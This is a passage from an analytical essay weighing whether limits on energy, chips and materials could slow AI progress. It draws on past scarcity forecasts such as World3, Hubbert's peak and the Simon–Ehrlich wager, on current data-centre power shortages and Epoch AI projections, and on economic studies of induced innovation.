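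The resource data are the least helpful. Herrington sets the stock to 1 in 1900 in every scenario and measures the fraction left. On that scale, the standard run and the doubled-resource run follow the same curve, although they differ only in the size of the resource. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) likewise warn in *Understanding Global Systems Today* that World3's measures of resources and pollution are hard to test with available data.

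In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) tried to improve the model's fit by using a program to vary 35 of the model's parameters, one at a time and over many rounds, to reduce the average error against eight data series. The error fell from 0.332 in the standard run to 0.272, while the doubled-resource run had an error of 0.347. The best-fitting run had 30 percent more of the resource than the standard run but still collapsed from depletion between 2024 and 2030.

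The program reached this fit partly by choosing values that make no sense. It raised the share of working-age people in the labour force from 75 to 102 percent and the delay before pollution does harm from 20 to 116 years. The fit for resources, food and human welfare got worse. The resource estimate also depended on where the search began. Starting from the standard run's value, the program settled slightly below it, and starting from twice that value, it settled 30 percent above. Nearly all these versions fit the past about equally well, and all of them collapse, because the collapse comes from the model's structure. Nebel and colleagues say that nobody should rely on the timing of the peak.

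Warm, who is sympathetic to the model and published on a blog that expects industrial decline, checked its timing. With the recalibrated values, the model's industrial output collapsed in 2025 or earlier, which he reports "did not occur". He blames data distorted by the Covid-19 pandemic. He then raised the assumed resource by another 19 percent, so that the model's industrial output matched world production of motor vehicles, and got a peak at about the present. He admits that vehicle production so far fits three different sizes of the resource. Revising an estimate is reasonable, but if the peak has to be moved whenever its date passes, the model has not yet been shown to predict it.

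### Hubbert's curve and shale oil

The American geologist M. King Hubbert made a narrower forecast, which at first succeeded. He argued that discoveries of oil in a region follow a bell-shaped curve and that production follows the same curve some years later, with its peak when half the oil is gone. His followers usually write the curve as

P / Q = k(1 − Q/U)

where P is a year's production, Q is everything produced so far, U is all the oil that the region will ever yield and k is the initial growth rate. If P/Q is plotted against Q, the points should fall on a straight line. Extending the line to zero gives U.

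In 1956 Hubbert forecast that American oil production outside Alaska would peak around 1970. The industry ignored him, but production did peak in 1970, at about 9.6 million barrels a day, and the oil crisis of 1973 made him famous.

The energy economist Mark Jaccard explains what later went wrong in *Peak Oil Will Get Us First Anyway*. U is not fixed, because the amount of recoverable oil depends on price and technique. BP's estimate of Canada's oil rose from 40 billion barrels in 1990 to 180 billion in 2000, once the oil sands became worth mining. Geologists had identified the Bakken shale under North Dakota in 1953, but companies did not develop it for fifty years because easier oil was cheaper. After prices began to climb in 2003, companies combined horizontal drilling with fracking, which cracks the rock with pressurized fluid. Bakken output rose from almost nothing to over a million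 barrels a day by 2015. American output doubled from 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to 10 million in 2018. It averaged 13.6 million in 2025, the highest in records going back to 1859, as the trade site Rigzone reported in *EIA Pushes 2026 USA Oil Output Forecast Closer to 14MM Bpd* (2026).

This refutes the symmetrical curve, but it is less comforting than optimists suggest. World oil prices rose from $3 to $12 a barrel in 1973 and to $40 in 1979, but American production in 2008 was only about half its 1970 level. Production took almost four decades to respond to the higher prices, and in the meantime the United States relied on imported oil, which the world as a whole cannot do. The case matters to the resource objection because a substitute did arrive, but too late for a forecast that counted on having it within twenty years.

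Forecasters applied the method to the whole world with less success. In 2012 the oceanographer James Murray and the chemist David King, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, argued in *Nature* that production of regular crude had hit a ceiling of 75 million barrels a day. Levi disputed their evidence in *How Not To Argue That We're Running Out Of Affordable Oil*. They had counted it as a bad sign that the share of its reserves the United States produced each year had fallen from 9 percent in 1980 to 6 percent. Levi replied that a breakthrough that doubled the reserves would immediately halve that share. He also noted that several large producers hold back output for political reasons, and that the essay left out oil from shale. American output has since more than doubled. Levi argued only that the essay failed to show that oil would become scarce, and did not claim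 that it would stay plentiful.

Optimists have misjudged the details too. In about 2009, the Foresight Institute expected new oil from a Shell project that heated shale underground until it released a liquid. Shell gave up the project in 2013, and the new oil came from fracking a different kind of shale.

### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that raw materials would get cheaper. Ehrlich, who wrote *The Population Bomb*, and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the basket cost more in 1990, after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would. All five metals fell in price, and Ehrlich posted a cheque for $576.07. The basket had lost about 58 percent of its value while the world's population grew by more than 800 million.

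The wager is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. It began soon after the commodity boom of the 1970s, when prices were high. The price of tin crashed in 1985 because a cartel of governments ran out of money to support it, not because of how much tin was in the ground. In 2010 the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski tested the bet over other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. The investor Jeremy Grantham calculated that Ehrlich would have won on four of the five metals if the bet had run from 1980 to 2011, when China was buying heavily.

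Metal prices swing with booms, wars and cartels, and over ten years these swings can hide any slow trend in scarcity, so the other decades in which Ehrlich would have won the bet do not vindicate him either. The bet still counts against his larger forecast that the 1970s and 1980s would be an age of scarcity in which famine killed hundreds of millions of people.

### A population singularity

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois forecast accelerating population growth in a *Science* paper titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They gave a reason for the acceleration as well as a curve. Most animals compete for food, so crowding slows their population growth, but people communicate and cooperate. A larger human population might therefore invent more, support itself better and grow faster.

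They assumed that the growth rate rises roughly in proportion to the population, N. The number of people added each year then rises with N², which is the kind of growth that becomes infinite at a finite date. They fitted the result to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and got

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The population doubles each time the years remaining fall by half. The typical error over two thousand years was about 7 percent. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population and wanted to draw attention to the growth rate.

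For decades the formula seemed to predict population well. Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to the date, there were slightly more people than it predicted. But the population growth rate had already started to fall by then.

| Year | Population by the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Growth by the formula (% a year) | Actual growth (% a year) |
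|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 1.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14.4 | 1.0 |

Actual population growth fell below the formula's rate in the mid-1970s. Because the population had exceeded the formula's predictions before then, its size continued to match them for another twenty years. Someone who checked only population size in 1994 would have missed that growth had departed from the formula two decades earlier. Comparisons of World3 with data have the same weakness, because the levels agree closely but the rates of change do not.

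*End of the world in 2026?*, a web page that lets readers refit the curve, attributes the failure to the lack of a resource limit in the model. The evidence does not support that. If food or materials had run short, death rates would have risen, but they fell, and food per person increased. The curve failed because women had fewer children. The average fell from about five in the 1960s to little more than two today. As people became richer and better educated and got access to contraception, they chose smaller families.

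The forecast failed because prosperity stopped leading to more births, which broke its feedback loop, even though more people did produce more inventions and the inventions did support more people. Singularity forecasters can answer that the number of machines doesn't depend on how many children people want, and that firms will build as many machines as they can sell or use. This is plausible, and it is why some growth models treat AI as a way of restoring the old loop. Even so, fitting the model to twenty centuries of data did not show that prosperity would stop leading to more births.

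### What failed forecasts can show

The forecasters of scarcity treated the stock of resources as known and left out how people respond to rising prices. Von Foerster treated a pattern of behaviour as a law. All of them drew confidence from how well their models fit years of growth, but rival models look alike over such years.

The failure of past scarcity forecasts doesn't prove that there is no limit. A missed date is evidence against that date and the assumptions behind it, but until a real limit is reached, a forecast that placed it too early looks the same as a forecast of a limit that doesn't exist. The sample is also small, and it is skewed because people remember forecasts that were dramatic and wrong. Everyone who judges the record lives in a civilisation that has not collapsed, so the record could hardly include a correct forecast of global collapse.

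The present case for energy decline avoids some of the old mistakes and does not require the world to run out of anything. Warm notes that world crude production in August 2025 was about the same as in November 2018, and that one field, the Permian Basin in Texas and New Mexico, has kept it from falling. By his figures, renewables supply about 17 percent of energy, and so far they have mostly added to fossil fuels without replacing them. Builders also need fossil fuels to make steel and cement for wind farms and to run the trucks and ships that carry the parts. New mines for the metals can take a decade or more. Higher prices may not fix this, because very expensive energy causes recessions, which cut the investment that new sources need. If all this is right, society will have to spend a growing share of its energy and capital on getting energy, as in World3, but the argument does not depend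 on that model's arbitrary numbers.

Part of this case has already been tested. Warm expected the Permian to start declining in 2026 and said that the outcome would be clear by May or June. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) was also pessimistic in February, when it forecast that national output would slip to 13.32 million barrels a day in 2027, according to Rigzone's *EIA Still Sees USA Oil Output Falling Next Year* (2026). By July it expected 14.03 million. In September, the EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) forecast a record for that year. An Emirates news agency report with the same title (2026) quotes the EIA as expecting Permian output to grow by 3 percent because of "higher crude oil prices". This response came within months, but it amounts to only about 5 percent of American output and is little guide to how long the field can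 keep growing.

More generally, flat production need not mean exhausted deposits, since producers restrain output and buyers switch fuels. According to the *Global Energy Assessment* of 2012, which Jaccard cites, people had burned about a sixth of the oil then known to be available, or about a twentieth if coal and gas converted into liquid fuel are included. Burning the rest would do enormous damage to the climate, so people should use less than the deposits would allow. Oil is also much easier to do without than it was in 1973, when it generated about a fifth of American electricity. It now generates less than 1 percent. Data centres run on electricity, so a peak in oil would affect them mainly by raising the cost of mining, transport and construction.

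On this evidence, depletion is unlikely to reduce the world's total energy supply within the next two decades. It is much more likely that energy will be expensive for years while builders replace one system with another. That could delay a singularity forecast to arrive soon, as the four decades between Hubbert's peak and shale oil would have done, without permanently limiting technology.

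## Power, chips and materials in the AI build-out

Companies building AI data centres now need more electricity, chips and metals than their suppliers planned for. If shortages are going to slow AI, the first signs should appear in the supply of these resources.

### How much electricity data centres use

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world total, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*, citing the International Energy Agency (IEA). They used 485 TWh in 2025, 17 percent more, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) reports that total electricity use grew 3 percent, so the data centres' share rose to about 1.7 percent. The IEA expects them to use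 950 TWh in 2030, around 3 percent of world demand. That is an average of 108 GW, compared with 55 GW in 2025.

Data centres caused only about a twelfth of the growth in the world's electricity use in 2025. Industry, household appliances and commercial buildings remained the main causes. At this scale AI is not close to exhausting the world's power supply.

The IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, published in 2025, projected that data centres would use 945 TWh of electricity in 2030, and the agency's projection has hardly changed since. The largest technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025 and planned to invest about 75 percent more in 2026, but the IEA says bottlenecks in power equipment and chips have made faster growth before 2030 less likely.

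Electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose by 50 percent in 2025, even as AI became more efficient. The IEA estimates that the energy used for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. But far more people now use AI, and generating video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer.

### The American power shortage

The shortage is most visible in the United States. In September 2026 the bank Morgan Stanley estimated that American data-centre developers would be 32 GW, or 34 percent, short of the power they need through 2028, according to CNA's *Nvidia, Broadcom shielded as AI power crunch hits chip supply chain*. The bank had already allowed for fuel cells and for generators that developers install on their own sites. ANI's *AI race may depend more on access to power, infrastructure* reports that the bank thinks the gap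 could reach 68 GW by 2029 and concluded that manufacturers are making more chips than there are places to put them.

The figure measures a gap between plans and supply, so it depends on how ambitious the plans are. If 32 GW is 34 percent of what developers want, they want about 94 GW and would get about 62 GW. The missing 32 GW is under 3 percent of the roughly 1,200 GW of generating capacity in the United States. American companies added an average of 25 GW of gas power a year between 2000 and 2010, a pace that could fill the gap in about fifteen months.

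Data centre developers lack the time to wait for grid power. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a 2024 study by the research institute Epoch AI, found that a gas or solar plant takes under two years to build, but that new plants had recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection and that a long-distance transmission line takes about ten years. Many developers have therefore turned to on-site gas generators. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 percent in 2025, which has created a shortage. The IEA calculates that a reliable on-site supply needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data centre draws.

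Installation crews may be scarcer than gas turbines. *Allarme di Morgan Stanley*, an article on the Italian commentary site Scenari Economici, reports that Morgan Stanley raised its estimate of the power shortfall to 38 GW in late October and that American crews can install only 10 to 20 GW of gas power a year. The 38 GW figure warrants caution because the emergency measures listed in the article add up to 56 GW, which would reduce its starting gap of 70 GW to 14 GW.

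If AI developers had 34 percent less power than they wanted, and their computing power fell short by the same share, growth at the recent rate would make up the loss in a little over five months. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A widening gap would cause a longer delay, because it would lower that growth rate. So far the expected delays are modest. EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026) reports that the bank expects about 5 GW of planned American capacity to slip to 2029.

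Developers can also use their existing power more efficiently. Nvidia told Bloomberg, in an article carried by the Los Angeles Times, that about 30 percent of the power entering data centres does not reach AI work, mostly because of cooling and losses along the way. Eliminating all of that waste would let the same supply run 43 percent more chips, which would roughly cancel the delay from the shortfall. However, this gain could be made only once, and no real data centre will eliminate all the waste.

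Some of the work will move abroad. Morgan Stanley has lowered its forecast of the American share of the world's computing capacity from 60 to 55 percent, according to ANI's *Morgan Stanley cuts US global computing share forecast to 55 pc*, and Nvidia plans 2 GW in Australia by 2027. The bank doubts other countries can absorb the whole shortfall. It says Europe has little spare power and slow planning, the Middle East is unstable, and Asia would have to burn more coal.

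### The Texas queue

Texas shows how hard it is to measure demand for power. By August 2026, developers had asked to connect more than 1,800 projects, about nine-tenths of them data centres, to the state's grid. The requests totalled over 474 GW, five times the highest demand the grid has ever met, according to the National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Developers often apply for sites they never build on. When the grid operator, ERCOT, sorted the larger and more advanced requests in September, it put 66 GW in its top tier and 128 GW in a second tier, and excluded 302 GW from its first group study.

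On 3 August Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres, and ERCOT stopped approving grid connections for any that would draw 75 megawatts or more. In September he also had the state's environmental agency stop issuing permits. The agency resumed in November, and FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that it soon approved a $24 billion SpaceX project. Large data centres with permits still need ERCOT's approval to connect to the grid, and by 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted its pause.

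A longer pause may follow. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November and takes office in January, has promised a moratorium until lawmakers pass stricter rules. Residents worry about water, noise and electricity bills, and developers have done little to reassure them. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that by 3 December only six of more than 400 projects had shown they were willing to publish their audit answers.

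Political limits have no fixed duration. A governor can stop a project in a day and allow it again a few months later, whereas a new power line takes about ten years however much people want it. Goldman Sachs expects political opposition to have little effect in the near term; Morgan Stanley is more worried. A ban in one state would probably send many projects elsewhere, but bans across many states would be much harder to avoid.

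### Memory, transformers and metals

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. A shortage developed in late 2025 and early 2026, and the IEA expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. Memory makers have moved production away from standard memory to serve AI customers. Ellis, in *The global memory shortage*, says that buyers of standard memory now wait more than 40 weeks. He works for a company that maintains old servers, so he gains when new ones are expensive, but the pattern he describes fits a shortage of factories. AI companies can outbid makers of laptops and phones, so other industries bear part of the cost.

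In 2024, Epoch AI found that transformers, which change the voltage of electricity between the power line and the chip, could take up to two years to arrive. Factory output limits the supply of transformers too, and demand has grown since 2024 because the power drawn by AI servers in a given space rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025.

Copper is closer to a natural limit, but still far from one. The US Geological Survey estimates reserves, the copper that miners could profitably extract today, at about 980 million tonnes, and miners produce about 23 million tonnes a year. At an industry estimate of 27 tonnes per megawatt, 100 GW of new data centres would need 2.7 million tonnes over several years, or about 12 percent of one year's output. Power lines would add to this. New mines open slowly, so a sudden rise in demand would raise prices and leave less copper for other buyers long before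 the ore ran out.

China refines nearly all the world's gallium, which is used in advanced power electronics, and about nine-tenths of its rare earths, which are used in the magnets of cooling fans and hard drives. Gallium is a by-product of aluminium refining, and the world's aluminium ore contains far more of it than anyone extracts, but China can still restrict the supply. It banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024 and suspended the ban about a year later. It has also required licences for exports of several rare earths since April 2025. Other countries can build refineries, but this takes years, and China can put them out of business by lowering its prices.

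| Input | What limits it now | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity in the United States | Time to build plants, lines and connections | About two years for a plant, five for a connection, ten for a long line |
| Connection to the Texas grid | Political consent | Four months so far, with no fixed end |
| High-bandwidth memory | Time to build factories | Until at least the end of 2027 |
| Transformers and gas turbines | Time to build factories | About two years for transformers, uncertain for turbines |
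| Copper | Time to open mines | A decade or more for new mines, less if other buyers give way |
| Gallium and rare earths | Control by one supplier | Weeks if China relents, years if others must build refineries |

The present shortages of power, chips and materials support the claim that supply cannot keep pace with the fastest plans. They are only weak evidence of a permanent limit, because none of them is caused by a lack of natural resources.

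### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI asked whether developers could keep quadrupling the computing power used to train the largest AI models every year until 2030. A training run would then take about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 probably needed in 2023. The study examined four constraints.

| Constraint | Expected supply for one developer by 2030 | Largest possible training run (operations) |
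|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power at several linked sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (pieces of words or their equivalent) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays inside the computer | Depends on network design | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

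The last constraint exists because training proceeds in steps, one after another. In each step, the chips process a batch of data and adjust the model, and signals need a minimum time to pass through the machine. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size they help less and less.

Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a 2030 training run by scaling up from Llama 3.1, a Meta model trained on 16,000 chips that drew 27 megawatts. If the trend continued, the 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. More efficient chips would cut the power by a factor of four, simpler arithmetic by two and longer training by three, or 24 in total. The run would therefore need roughly 200 times Llama 3.1's power, or about 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI concluded that such a run was likely to be possible and that power would be the first constraint, followed by chips.

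Two years later, Epoch AI's ranking of the constraints looks right. Power and memory are now the main shortages, and memory was one of the two bottlenecks it identified within chip production. Its main error was to underestimate how fast demand would rise. It projected total American data-centre capacity of about 90 GW in 2030, while Morgan Stanley's figures imply that developers want at least that much by 2028. The current shortfall therefore partly reflects the industry's attempt to grow faster than Epoch AI forecast.

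The hardware has kept up with the trend so far. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, growing about 3.3-fold a year. If training runs also keep getting 20 percent longer each year, as they did before 2024, the largest possible run grows nearly fourfold a year.

That may not last, because the world's total supply of AI computing power is growing more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of it in 2025, so leading developers can outgrow the total for a while by taking a larger share. If these three started with a quarter and their use grew fourfold a year, they would need all of it within about three years. After that they could grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch AI's 2025 follow-up, *AI in 2030*, still judged growth to 2030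 feasible but named shortages of chips or energy, nervous investors and tight regulation among the most likely causes of a slowdown. Epoch AI also estimated that year that the leading AI supercomputer would need 9 GW of power in June 2030, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*.

Growth in measured capabilities has not slowed either. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI models into one score. The best score rose from 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. This is about 14 points a year, and the rise was, if anything, faster in the second interval. The index shows that shortages had not slowed progress in the leading models by September 2026, but they could still do so later. The developers trained these models on chips and power that they had secured earlier,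 and most of the shortage that Morgan Stanley expects is still to come.

### Progress on fixed hardware

If supplies of power and chips stopped growing, AI could still improve through better software. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. This is a 2.8-fold improvement a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew 2.6-fold, so capacity per unit of computing power grew about 1.8-fold. Some of that gain may come from newer chip designs.

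A rough calculation suggests that AI would keep improving if the hardware used for training stopped growing, but much more slowly. If that hardware grows fourfold a year and software efficiency grows 2.8-fold, the combined increase is about 11-fold a year. With software gains alone, the same increase would take about two years and four months. Across the range of estimates for software efficiency, it would take from one year and ten months to three years and four months.

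Even this may be too optimistic, because researchers made those software gains while their hardware was growing rapidly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that most of the gain they could explain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, so a developer who can't build larger systems would get less from discoveries of this kind.

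AI systems doing research might make up for this by working much faster than people, but they too need computing power. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* estimates that training, experiments and running models for users each currently take roughly a third of it. If the hardware is fixed, giving more computing power to one use leaves less for the others. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves limits on experiments and training out of its model, so its favourable results for software-driven growth hold only if those limits don't constrain that growth.

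Whitfill and Wu's estimates of how far research labour can replace computing power, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, depend heavily on the form of their model. In both versions, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to

A^φ × F^λ

where A is the quality of existing algorithms and F is research effort, a combination of computing power and labour. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. If λ is below 1, researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. Now suppose that AI can do the researchers' jobs and that hardware is fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is above 1, algorithms improve explosively when φ + λ is greater than 1. If the elasticity is below 1, extra researchers soon add almost nothing, and an explosion requires φ alone to exceed 1. In that case human researchers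 could have started one without AI's help, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

They infer the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the firms used far more of it per employee. The baseline specification gives an elasticity of 2.58, well above 1. When the price of labour relative to computing power rose by 1 percent, the firms used about 2.6 percent more computing power per employee.

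The other specification counts the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models rather than the raw quantity of computing power. Because leading models grew so fast, each experiment became more expensive relative to wages even as computing power became cheaper. The resulting elasticity estimate is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

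The baseline specification uses better data, but controlling for the size of training runs completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if the baseline were right. Both estimates rest on only 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second specification, this means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they admit that the estimate "could be badly wrong". We therefore can't tell from these data whether an intelligence explosion could run on fixed hardware.

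In the second specification, the ability to predict the results of large experiments from small ones makes no difference in the long run if it stays fixed, but would gradually remove the bottleneck if it kept improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that a shortage of computing power for training could still hold AI back even if experiments did not.

### Machines that build machines

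The time needed to build power stations and factories depends partly on how many people can build them. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, considers what would happen if AI and robots could do all of this work. Machines could then make more machines, including the robots that replace workers, and economic growth would no longer depend on growth in the human workforce. He calls this an industrial explosion. Unlike an intelligence explosion, it needs no new inventions once AI can do human work.

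He bases his estimate on American government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He uses them to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if robots did the work and companies reinvested everything they produced. At that rate, physical output could double about once a year. If half of the output went to consumers, it would double every 20 months.

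A simpler example shows why construction times matter. Suppose that $100 of machinery produces $70 worth of new machinery a year, after replacing what wears out. If the new machinery starts work at once, the stock doubles in about twelve months. If it takes L years to build, the growth rate g must satisfy

g = 0.7 × e^(−gL)

because the machinery that starts work today comes from the smaller economy of L years ago. A one-year delay stretches the doubling time to about 19 months, and a two-year delay stretches it to 24. Binder's more detailed calculation also gives a doubling time of well under two years with construction delays included. In Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, the institute reports that a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, sometimes as little as six, and over two years in most Western countries. It also found that wartime demand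 made production grow only 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast in the most comparable past cases.

Binder expects a slower start, with electricity generation taking about four years to double and then another two to double again. In the United States, a doubling in four years would mean adding nearly 120 GW of average output every year, while developers are struggling to find 32 GW over several years. He says robots would do the construction, but companies would first have to build the robots with today's factories and workers. He acknowledges that current AI is not close to doing everything that people can. The IEA, which assumes a much smaller productivity gain, estimates that AI-driven economic growth would raise world energy demand by only 1 to 4 percent by 2035.

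Binder thinks natural resources would not stop the explosion. Mining makes up only about 1 percent of output, and if its costs rose tenfold, its share would still be less than a tenth. Cheap oil would run short once the economy had grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last longer, and an economy that ran on solar, batteries and nuclear power instead would still double about every two years.

The 1 percent share offers limited reassurance because a scarce input's initial share of costs does not show how much it will matter later, as the example of energy with a low elasticity showed. Binder's calculation also assumes fixed production methods, so copper demand would double every year if output did. Under the depletion formula for a growing economy, the 980 million tonnes of reserves would then run out in less than five years. Known and undiscovered deposits together may hold about 5.6 billion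 tonnes, which would add about two and a half years.

But the economy would be about 30 times its present size by the time copper reserves ran out. Long before then, higher prices would push manufacturers to use more aluminium and miners to work poorer ore. Binder also expects new technology to make his assumptions obsolete within a few doublings. A copper shortage might therefore slow or end an industrial explosion, but it would not prevent one from starting.

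Governments might hold back an industrial explosion through regulation. Binder argues that such regulation could not last long, because machines could build an automated economy almost anywhere and the places that allowed it would become rich. The response to the American power shortage gives this some support, since companies are already moving part of their planned computing to Australia and Asia. But an industrial explosion would need far more land, power lines and mines than data centres do, and all of these would require permission.

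## Statistical studies of scarcity and invention

When power, chips or metals become expensive, inventors can earn more by finding ways to use less of them. The economist John Hicks made this argument in 1932, and it is the basis of the theory of induced innovation. The concentration reply depends on Hicks's argument, which economists have since tested on cotton and energy.

### When scarcity attracts research

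Hicks's argument leaves out the size of the market. If little American cotton reaches Britain, few mills will buy a machine designed for it, and an inventor may do better with a machine for Indian cotton. In 2002 the economist Daron Acemoglu put both effects into one model. Hanlon (2013), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, adapts the model to the cotton trade and gives the value of a new machine design as

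V = βp^(1/β)Z / r

where Z is the quantity of the input that the machine handles, p is the price of the goods made from it, β is the input's share of costs and r is the interest rate. A shortage lowers Z, which makes the design less valuable, but it also raises p, which makes the design more valuable. If buyers can easily switch to goods made from something else, p hardly rises and the smaller market decides the matter. If they can't, the higher price wins.

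When an input becomes scarcer relative to its substitute, its relative technology rises if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1 and falls if σ is above 1. In the long run, the relative technology settles at (Z₁/Z₂)^(σ−1) and the relative price at (Z₁/Z₂)^(σ−2), where Z₁/Z₂ is the input's supply relative to its substitute's. The table applies these formulas to an input whose relative supply halves. Every figure is relative to the substitute and starts at 1.

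| Elasticity of substitution | Technology for the scarce input | Its price before technology responds | Its price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 4.00 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 1.59 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.26 | 0.50 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, research moves towards the scarce input and partly offsets the rise in its price. At 3, research moves so strongly to the substitute that the scarce input's relative price falls below its level before the shortage. Either response can relieve a shortage. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* applies the theory to clean and dirty energy. It concludes that if the two are substitutes, using up an exhaustible fuel helps shift invention towards clean energy, even without any policy.

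An elasticity below 1 is the important case for the resource objection, because a fixed supply of energy then caps output. In this case, research also shifts towards saving energy, which raises the cap.

### Inventing for the substitute

In 1860 the American South supplied 77 percent of Britain's raw cotton and India 17 percent. After the Civil War began in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded the southern ports, and the output of Britain's cotton industry fell by as much as half. The mills turned to Indian cotton, which was hard to use. Its small seeds clung to the fibre, and middlemen added dirt and salt water to make it heavier. American saw gins, which separated seeds from fibre, cut the short Indian fibres to pieces.

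The cotton shortage during the American Civil War is a good natural experiment, because British inventors did not cause the war and the British government hardly intervened. Hanlon collected data on nearly 119,000 British patents and compared eight groups of machinery for preparing and spinning cotton and other fibres. The averages in his 2013 draft imply about two gin patents a year before the war, sixteen a year from 1862 to 1865 and three a year afterwards. Patents for openers and scutchers, which loosen and clean cotton, also increased, but the increase is not statistically significant in every test. Patents for wool, linen and silk did not increase similarly. Owners later paid a substantial fee to renew fewer than one patent in five, and the number of gin patents renewed this way also rose, so the new gins were not all trivial.

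Inventors were making Indian cotton usable, as the theory predicts for close substitutes, rather than mainly trying to save cotton. An effort to save cotton would have focused on combing and carding machines, which wasted the most, but combing patents did not increase and carding patents increased only weakly.

Prices fit this account too. Indian cotton became cheaper relative to American cotton in 1861 and 1862, when large amounts of it reached the market, but its relative price recovered from 1863 as the new machines appeared. By 1866 the relative price was about as high as in 1858, although Britain had five times as much Indian cotton. Brazilian cotton, for which Hanlon found no burst of invention, stayed relatively cheap. The published version, *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon 2015), concludes that the shortage caused both the new technology and the rebound in price.

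The draft's weak part is its estimates of the elasticity, which range from 22 to 120. It derives them from 23 years of prices, using the length of the American growing season to isolate changes in supply. Taken literally, an elasticity of 22 means that doubling the relative supply of Indian cotton would eventually improve its relative technology about two-million-fold. The estimates support the claim that Indian and American cotton were close substitutes, but they can't be used to predict how much invention a shortage will produce.

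### Saving the scarce input

Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, studied American patents from 1970 to 1994 in fields such as solar power, fuel cells and waste heat recovery. He found that energy prices and the quality of earlier knowledge both had strong positive effects on a field's share of all patents. He measured quality by how often later patents cited older ones.

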